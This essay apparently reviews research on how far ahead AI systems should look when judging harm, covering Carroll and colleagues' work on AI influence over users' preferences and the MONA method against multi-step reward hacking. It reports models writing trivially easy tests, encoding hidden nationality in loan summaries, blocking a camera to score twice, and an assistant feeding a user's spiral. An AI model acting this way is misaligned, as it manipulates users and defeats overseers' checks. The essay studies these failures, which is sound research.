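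Their Theorem 1 formalises the second effect for cases in which a person has two possible states of mind, the results of each action are certain, and one action moves her permanently from the first state to the second. Suppose the AI can earn a higher average score per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original person. Then, if the horizon is long enough, maximising real-time reward always means changing her.

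A long horizon can reward changing someone because the loss is limited, while the gain grows with every further step. For Bob, the gain is 90 points a step (100 instead of 10). The loss is 200 points, because he scores the first conspiracy theory −100 instead of +100. The gain exceeds the loss after about 2.2 steps, so the AI needs a horizon of three steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies.

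The theorem doesn't imply that the change is bad. A good teacher may lead a pupil who dislikes music to love it, and the same formula would reward the teaching. But the formula also treats the scores of two different selves as if they were on a single scale. If an AI merely got someone to use the scale more generously, a form of response shift, it would meet the theorem's condition without improving her life.

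Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. One could object that Bob, knowing the horizon was long, should have protected himself by scoring the first step far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever.

### Whose ratings should the AI maximise?

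If the horizon can't prevent unwanted influence, perhaps a better choice of standpoint can. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose standpoint it uses | What it gets right | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Whoever lives through a moment judges it | Rewards changing people into easier raters |
| Final reward | The person at the end | People often judge better in retrospect | Ignores every earlier self, so winning over the last one is enough |
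| Initial reward | The person at the start | A changed person can't raise the score | Locks in old values, or makes the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Allows for ordinary changes of mind | Gives no credit for growth the AI makes possible, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how her values develop | Rules out influence | Often leaves only inaction |
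| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Gives no reward for slow manipulation | Ignores delayed costs and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Works if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice, and the AI may still push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | No version does worse by its own values than without the AI | Often leaves only inaction |

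The first three correspond to standpoints people also take when judging harm. Real-time reward scores experience as it happens, including after adaptation has softened a loss. Final reward scores the whole period, including the bad early weeks, by the values the person ends up with. It favours influencing Bob even over a one-step horizon, because once he has become a conspiracy theorist he approves of the influence. Initial reward uses the values the person held before the action.

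Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble some of these objectives, although nobody chose them for that reason. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. It also resembles myopic reward, because it scores one answer at a time. Hindsight simulation has raters judge after the outcome, but it would share final reward's weakness if the conversation had changed what the user wanted.

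Initial reward can preserve values that are unhealthy or outdated, although it may seem the safest of the three. If developers learn a therapy client's values while he still endorses an unhealthy way of thinking, and then train a chatbot on those values over long conversations, the chatbot will encourage that thinking even if he would have come to question it. Retraining might not help, because a client who still thinks that way would endorse it again. Values can also become outdated without any AI influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that people's preferences may shift over time in ways that undermine standard training methods, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about assistants that personalise their answers to a user's current preferences.

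An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the opposite failure. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. With encouragement from an AI, he would become one and then hate it, scoring his life −10 at every step. An AI maximising initial reward would keep encouraging him forever, because the man he used to be would have approved, even though the encouragement changes him into someone who no longer holds his original values.

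Another example shows why a formula based on ratings can't be enough. Diana is lying on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised, she is glad of them and wants more. The scores are the same as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories".

| Objective | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist? | Pushes the poet? | Shows clickbait? | Nudges Diana? |
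|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | No | Only at the last step | Yes |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Initial reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No | No |

The table assumes that Bob and Diana start in their original states. It leaves out privileged reward, whose results depend on which version of the person someone picks. The columns for Bob and Diana are identical because the two problems are mathematically the same. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the sofa. To do both, it would need information that the scores don't contain, such as whether the influence involves deception or whether Diana signed up for a trainer.

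### Giving every possible self a veto

The last objective in the list tries to avoid choosing between a person's selves. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when a person in state of mind $\theta$ judges the whole period, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD picks a policy that passes this test, chosen so that no other passing policy scores higher for one self without scoring lower for another.

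The test protects Bob because his original self scores any exposure to conspiracy theories below doing nothing. It also stops the trainer from helping Diana, because her tired self objects. In four of the five examples Carroll and colleagues work through, only inaction passes, though in the clickbait case they count showing ordinary news as inaction.

The test favours inaction so often because an action fails if any reachable self would prefer inaction, however unlikely or strange that self is. A self counts as reachable if any policy of the AI could produce it, including a manipulative policy that the AI will never follow. Suppose the adviser could, by weeks of flattery, turn the baker into someone who would rather lose money than hear criticism. That version of the baker would prefer silence, so the candid answer fails the test even if the adviser never flatters her. A more persuasive AI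 could create more selves, so the test may permit it fewer actions.

The fifth example has the opposite problem. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so an AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD favours this because each version of him, judging by its own fixed target, would rather he drank two units than one. The test doesn't count the anxiety, because each version's anxiety is the same whether he drinks one unit or two. Judged moment by moment, his score falls from −1 to −5, so a policy can satisfy every possible self and still make the actual person feel worse.

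Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too restrictive, and suggest that if no action satisfies it, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for a recommender that might spread conspiracy theories, but less convincing for teaching, therapy or candid advice, where the purpose is often to change how someone thinks.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, hold that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so developers should control how they do it. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, based on accurate beliefs, endorsed on reflection and protected against manipulation. They also sort preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. These layers could help to separate Diana's case from Bob's. Diana's wish to stay on the sofa is a momentary want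 that may conflict with a long-held wish to be fit, while conspiracy theories could change Bob's beliefs and his sense of who he is. Someone still has to decide which layer should prevail. Reflective endorsement is also an uncertain safeguard, because an AI that has changed someone's values may also have changed what they endorse on reflection.

### Training on the next step, judging by the long run

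A developer can also keep the AI's own horizon short and leave the foresight to an overseer, as in MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Farquhar and colleagues train an agent to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward also strengthens the earlier actions that made it possible. In MONA it doesn't, so training gives the agent no reason to use one step to set up a trick that pays off in the next.

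The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, giving it the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning in the two with language models:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests, which even bad code could pass. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did better on hidden, high-quality ones.
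- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and did about as well as it could without using nationality.
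- **Moving boxes.** An agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it did the job properly.

The box experiment also tested intermediate horizons. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but when the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with very noisy forecasts, Farquhar and colleagues could find a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating.

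None of these experiments involved changing a person's values, but the method could apply there too. In the clickbait example, an overseer who looks one step further would add 3 to clickbait's immediate score of 10, because she expects the reader to be disillusioned, and 8 to the news score of 8. News then scores higher, 16 to 13, because the evaluation horizon is two steps, even though the system's optimisation horizon is only one.

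This separation doesn't settle which of Bob's values the overseer should use. If she judges the next two steps by his original values, showing conspiracy theories throughout scores −300 and doing nothing scores 30. If she forecasts the ratings he will give, showing conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing still scores 30, so she will approve of influencing him. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, meaning a perfect forecast of future reward under the best plan, MONA finds a plan that is also optimal for ordinary reinforcement learning. So MONA protects Bob only if the overseer doesn't count the ratings he would give after being influenced.

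The protection also weakens if approval depends on actual outcomes. In another loan experiment, the overseer scored each summary by having a separate, fixed model use it to make the loan decision. The first model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this helped the second model decide. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want the overseer to judge plans in advance, which they consider safer than hindsight feedback for very capable future systems.

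That advice conflicts with the case for hindsight, because rating an action in advance also rewards flattery. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, where a single answer earns an undeserved reward. The agent can still gain by convincing the overseer that its action will turn out well. Hindsight can correct this kind of error. MONA deals with schemes that take several steps, so a developer worried about both problems would need to combine it with some other way of checking single answers.

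### What the protection costs

MONA limits an agent to plans whose value its overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. An adviser might similarly miss an unusual plan that would have saved the baker's business.

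Farquhar and colleagues thought this trade-off wasn't worthwhile for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could still find and fix. They expected that to change as agents learned strategies that people can't evaluate.

The source of the approval also matters a great deal. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reused the box-moving task but replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples. The learned overseer scored each action by estimating the probability that it was part of the intended behaviour and subtracting the probability that it was part of cheating.

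| Training method | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original experiment. The third comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the 0% may reflect weak training more than good oversight. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task properly or start cheating again. Until someone runs a longer experiment, the 99.9% shows only what MONA can do with an overseer that nobody has outside a toy problem.

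MONA also removes only the incentive to change people, and an AI can change someone without any incentive, just by talking to her every day. Anderson and colleagues describe a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story. The assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency while his sleep and eating deteriorated over days. They attribute such behaviour to training that favours whatever keeps the next turn smooth and rewarding. Denton and colleagues write that one possible long-term effect of regular use is that people unconsciously take on an AI's traits or beliefs. If they are right, a developer who never trains on a long horizon still needs to check how users change over long periods.

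*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes going further and using such checks in training, either as limits the AI must respect or as part of its reward. One of its examples is deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. As in Bob's case, if the measure is a user's own rating of how she is doing, the AI can gain by changing how she rates herself. Her score on a test of whether she can still do a task unaided is harder to raise in that way, though the test wouldn't detect a change in what she wants.

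## What should an agent and its overseers do when horizons disagree?

An agent should usually tell the person about the conflict and let her choose. It shouldn't cause serious distress for the sake of a later benefit unless she agrees or the evidence for that benefit is strong. Its overseers should then check, on dates they set beforehand, whether the benefit arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI already ask their models to do much of the work of informing people and seeking their agreement, but their guidance doesn't specify how far ahead a model should look.

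### What developers ask for now

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while making clear that other sources of support matter too.

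They also warn against paternalism. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and avoid moralising, giving too many warnings or doubting that she can handle information.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the old and new versions, describes the new version's five core values as a framework for handling tensions between individuals and society, and between the instruction at hand and long-term goals.

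Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the main passage on the second tension. The model should consider how a user might respond to information she lacks, consequences she has overlooked or more time to think. She might later regret an angry email, or realise that the harder choice fits her deeper commitments. The model can raise these points, but it may not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

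In one of the new examples, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model breaks the rules if it places the order straight away or flatly refuses. The approved response is to ask whether he means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. 日本時事新聞 also describes a rule for users who want to learn a skill but ask for something that would bypass the learning. The model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together.

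Both companies' guidance would settle the baker's case without the need to choose a horizon. Askell and Carlsmith rule out even white lies, so Claude couldn't tell her that her plan was sound. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The horizon matters more when all the options are honest. For example, an adviser might have to decide whether to volunteer bad news the baker hasn't asked about, or whether to keep writing her emails when she is losing the ability to write them herself.

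For such cases, the guidance leans toward the long term, but Askell and Carlsmith don't specify in these passages how long that is or how much weight is "appropriate". They also want people to leave a conversation "feeling better off" and to feel in general that Claude has had a positive impact on their lives. The candid answer would fail the first test but might pass the second, and Askell and Carlsmith don't rank the two in the passage.

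According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The time horizon then depends on how far ahead the model can predict, so a model that predicts better would have to consider consequences further in the future.

It is also partly unclear which point in time a person's view should be taken from. A student might approve of relying on an AI for her essays when she starts, regret it after a year, and stop minding after two because she no longer cares about writing. Each of these could be her view on reflection. OpenAI's passage is somewhat clearer because, under it, the model helps her reflect before the action and then leaves the decision to her.

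The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes one explicit time limit. When an agent and a user agree on what the agent may do by itself, the agreement must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new agreement. The timer limits how long the agent can act, but it doesn't set the period over which the effects of those actions are counted.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals, and Constantin reports a similar admission from OpenAI. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example is arguably one of them, since asking a question takes only a few seconds of the user's time.

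### Six possible rules

A harder case needs a rule for when early and late effects conflict. At least six rules are candidates, and they lead to different judgments even in the baker's case.

An agent that judges harm by immediate distress will tend to favour reassurance. This rule works best when the promised benefit is doubtful, because the agent can often see that someone is upset, while it can only forecast the benefit. But the rule would forbid exposure therapy and much honest criticism, and it misses any harm that people don't feel at first.

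Judging harm by the outcome after people have adapted favours candour, since the baker ends up better off. This approach suits brief pains such as having a tooth out. However, it ignores any suffering before the measurement and counts whatever people learn to live with as acceptable. It could even favour a permanent loss over a temporary one.

Summing the whole path over 26 weeks also favours candour. This rule is the most complete of the six, and it works well when the same person suffers the losses, receives the gains and keeps roughly the same values throughout. But it lets a tiny gain outweigh severe suffering if the gain lasts long enough. A gain of 0.1 points a week for twenty years adds up to 104 points, more than the loss from seventeen weeks as bad as the baker's first one. Few people would want an adviser to put them through those seventeen weeks based on a forecast.

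An agent could instead require an action to be acceptable at every horizon, so that the running total never falls below zero. Both of the adviser's answers fail at some horizon, and silence passes only because it is the baseline. Carroll and colleagues' test, which gives every possible self a veto, also tends to leave only inaction.

That tendency is useful when an agent is about to delete files or send money, since waiting an hour usually does little harm. For advice, a cap on losses would be more practical, though someone would have to choose it. If the running total may never fall below −10 in the first year, candour is acceptable because its lowest point is −9, but reassurance is not, because its total drops below the limit in week 30.

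Under another rule, the agent follows the horizon that the person chose in advance. A week ahead, the baker wants a candid answer, so the agent would give her one even if she would rather avoid it on the day. The rule works well for lapses that people can see coming, but badly if she made the choice without understanding it, if her circumstances have changed since, or if someone steered her into it.

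In the lava cake example, OpenAI treats the user's earlier request as a reason to ask, so the user isn't stuck with an outdated instruction. But a user with a craving can answer each time that this cake is an exception.

A notice period would be firmer. Suppose the baker can switch her adviser from candid to gentle whenever she likes, but the change takes effect a week later. If she wants to avoid criticism on Monday, switching will spare her only the following Monday's, which she still wants to hear. So she will switch only if she has really changed her mind. The notice period should never stop her from ending a conversation or getting help in a crisis.

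The last candidate treats acute distress as a harm that needs either the person's consent or a strong justification. It allows exposure therapy, because the patient agrees to it, but counts against the treatment of Dax Cowart, who refused it.

This rule has two gaps. Asking someone whether she wants to hear bad news can give the news away. The rule also permits the reassuring answer, which leaves the baker worse off without ever causing her acute distress. It therefore works best together with a sum over the whole path. An adviser can use the sum to judge which option is likely to leave her better off, and the need for consent limits what the adviser may put her through to get there.

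### What decides between them

An agent has the strongest reason to be cautious when nobody can undo its action. Suppose it is 70% confident that its user would welcome an action worth 10 points to her, but she loses 20 points if it is wrong. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$. If the agent asks first, which takes one point of her time, the expected value rises to $0.7\times10-1=6$. But if she could completely reverse a mistake with two points of effort, acting at once would have an expected value of $0.7\times10-0.3\times2=6.4$, which is better than asking.

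OpenAI used similar reasoning in the 2025 version. An assistant asked to clean up a user's inbox offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and to show her a list before unsubscribing her from anything. OpenAI also cautioned against asking for confirmation too often, because users then approve everything out of habit. Askell and Carlsmith also count needless questions in simple tasks as a fault, but they don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked.

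Forecasts also become less reliable further into the future, which is a better reason than impatience to give later effects less weight. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that the adviser's answer stops making a difference to the baker, perhaps because she moves away or finds another job. The expected effect then shrinks by 5% each week, as it would with a weekly discount factor of 0.95. With the baker's figures, candour does better than reassurance as long as that chance is below about 9.6% a week, and better than silence as long as it is below about 8.7%. An agent that can't predict whether its effects will last ten weeks or a hundred has a weak case for causing pain now.

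The person who suffers first may not be the one who benefits later. Adding up everyone's welfare can hide this, and so can adding up one person's welfare over her life if she may not live to see the benefit. 日本時事新聞 reports that the new Model Spec requires the model to have explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than her request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This rule protects the user well but protects other people less, because the user can't consent on their behalf.

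Later approval deserves less weight when the agent helped to produce it. If the baker comes to approve of her adviser's influence, an overseer can ask whether she would have objected beforehand to how the adviser changed her mind. If she would have, as Bob would have objected to the conspiracy theories, her later approval is poor evidence that she is better off.

An agent trained to complete tasks can also easily excuse harm by promising a later benefit. It can nearly always describe a future in which the harm proves worthwhile, and nobody can disprove it today. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they think firm rules make sense when mistakes are very serious, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Causing serious distress for a distant benefit can easily involve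 all three.

This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes causing distress. A plausible theory wouldn't be enough, since psychological debriefing had one. Exposure therapy meets the standard because trials support it.

### What the agent can do, and what its overseers can do

An agent has to act before it can see the consequences, so it relies on forecasts. It can ask the person a question when the answer depends on what she values, warn her when she seems to lack a relevant fact, or delay when better information will arrive soon. But delay can also do harm. The baker, for example, keeps accepting underpriced orders while the adviser waits for a better moment to mention her prices.

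An agent shouldn't use its view of the long run to justify resisting correction. 日本時事新聞 quotes a new principle in the Model Spec that the model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident, and that this judgement doesn't override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for the model. Askell and Carlsmith ask much the same of Claude. If an agent expects a decision to turn out badly in a year, it can tell its overseers and leave the decision with them.

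In March 2026, OpenAI gave a related reason for not having its models pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. It said that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean the company was making moral judgments at a very broad level. A model that privately chose a time horizon for each user would be making many millions of smaller judgments of the same kind.

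The overseers may be the developer, the company that runs the service, a regulator or an outside auditor. Unlike the agent, they have time to follow up with users after a week, three months and a year. They should choose those dates before they see any results. Otherwise, an evaluator could make the candid answer look harmful or beneficial just by picking the date.

Overseers can also compare users with similar people whom the action didn't affect, ideally by assigning people at random or introducing a change in stages. The follow-up needs to measure what people can do as well as how they feel.

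Single outcomes depend partly on luck, so overseers should check many of an agent's forecasts together. Suppose an adviser predicted that each of 100 bakers had an 80% chance of acting on its advice. If the forecasts were accurate, about 80 bakers would act on it, and the number would usually fall between 72 and 88. If only 60 did, the adviser is overconfident, and overseers should trust its promises of later benefit less.

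Using the follow-ups directly as a training reward would bring back the incentive to change the people who give the ratings. It would be safer to use them to improve the overseers' forecasts, and to have the overseers approve or reject the agent's plans in advance, as in MONA. That wouldn't remove the incentive completely, because the overseers would still learn from ratings that past versions of the agent had influenced.

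### Three cases

The table shows what each rule recommends when a patient doesn't know she has a serious diagnosis, when a company is considering closing an AI companion service, and when a government agency is considering cutting a payment and the recipient would later adjust to the loss. In the baseline, the patient doesn't hear the news, the service stays open and the payment continues.

| Rule | Bad medical news | Closing a companion service | Cutting a benefit payment |
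|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by immediate distress | Don't tell her | Keep it open | Don't cut it |
| Judge by the adapted outcome | Tell her, however abruptly | Close it if most users recover | Cut it, since she will adjust |
| Sum the whole path | Tell her if the time to plan and get treatment outweighs the distress | Depends on how long users grieve and what replaces the service | Don't cut it for her sake, since she only loses |
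| Require acceptability at every horizon | Don't tell her | Keep it open | Don't cut it |
| Follow the person's advance choice | Tell her as much as she asked to know | Follow the terms she chose when she joined | No guidance, unless she agreed to conditions |
| Require consent or strong justification for distress | Ask first, then tell her | Close it only for a good reason, with notice | Cut it only for a strong reason other than her adjustment |

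An advance choice helps most with bad news. SPIKES, a widely taught protocol for doctors, says that before giving a patient the news, the doctor should find out how much she wants to know. If a doctor asks only when the news is bad, the patient can guess that it is bad from the question. A health app could avoid this by asking every patient, before the test, how she wants to receive the result.

Suppose an app receives a scan showing cancer on a Friday evening, and the patient can't speak to a doctor until Monday. If she asked beforehand to get her results at once, the app should show her the scan and tell her whom she can call that night. If she said she would rather hear from a doctor, it should wait, unless the delay would affect her treatment. While it waits, it shouldn't tell her the scan was clear. Under Askell and Carlsmith's standard of honesty, Claude could withhold information but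 not deceive her. Showing her the result can't be undone, whereas waiting until Monday leaves both options open.

The overseers should ask some patients within weeks whether they received what they had asked for. After a year, some may have died, and the rest would judge the news partly by how their illness had turned out.

A companion service is a harder case because both closing it and keeping it open may hurt people, and nobody has followed users long enough to know how most of them recover. If the company has run out of money, it can choose only how to close. Announcing a definite closing date early seems better than closing suddenly or hinting that the companion might return. When they join, users could also choose how much notice they want and whether they would like a final conversation.

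If the company closes the service because it thinks users have become too dependent, it should test whether they are better off later. It could close the service for a randomly chosen half of its users in March and for the rest in June, give everyone the same amount of notice, and compare the two groups between those dates. The comparison would be imperfect, since the June group would know they were going to lose the service too, but it would be much better than counting complaints. If the March group was doing clearly worse by late May, the company could delay the June closure.

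In the third case, the early distress fades while the loss continues. Suppose an agency cuts a woman's payment by £50 a week. Her life satisfaction drops by 0.4 points and then recovers steadily over a year, for a total loss of 0.2 point-years. At the Treasury's value of about £13,000 per WELLBY, that comes to £2,600. But over ten years, she loses £26,000 in income. An evaluator who looked only at satisfaction would conclude that the agency had saved ten times the value of the harm.

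The figures would be misleading if she had adjusted by heating only one room and no longer visiting her sister. She might not miss the visits after a year, but she would still have lost them. The agency may have a good reason for the cut, such as a change in her eligibility or greater need elsewhere. But it can't use her adjustment as a reason, because the cut forced her to adjust.

An AI agent that handles benefit payments should flag a proposed cut and keep paying until a person has reviewed it. The agency can usually recover an overpayment later, but it can't give a recipient back a home lost over unpaid rent. The agent's overseers should compare people whose payments were cut with similar people whose payments continued, looking at rent arrears, missed meals and unheated rooms as well as satisfaction.
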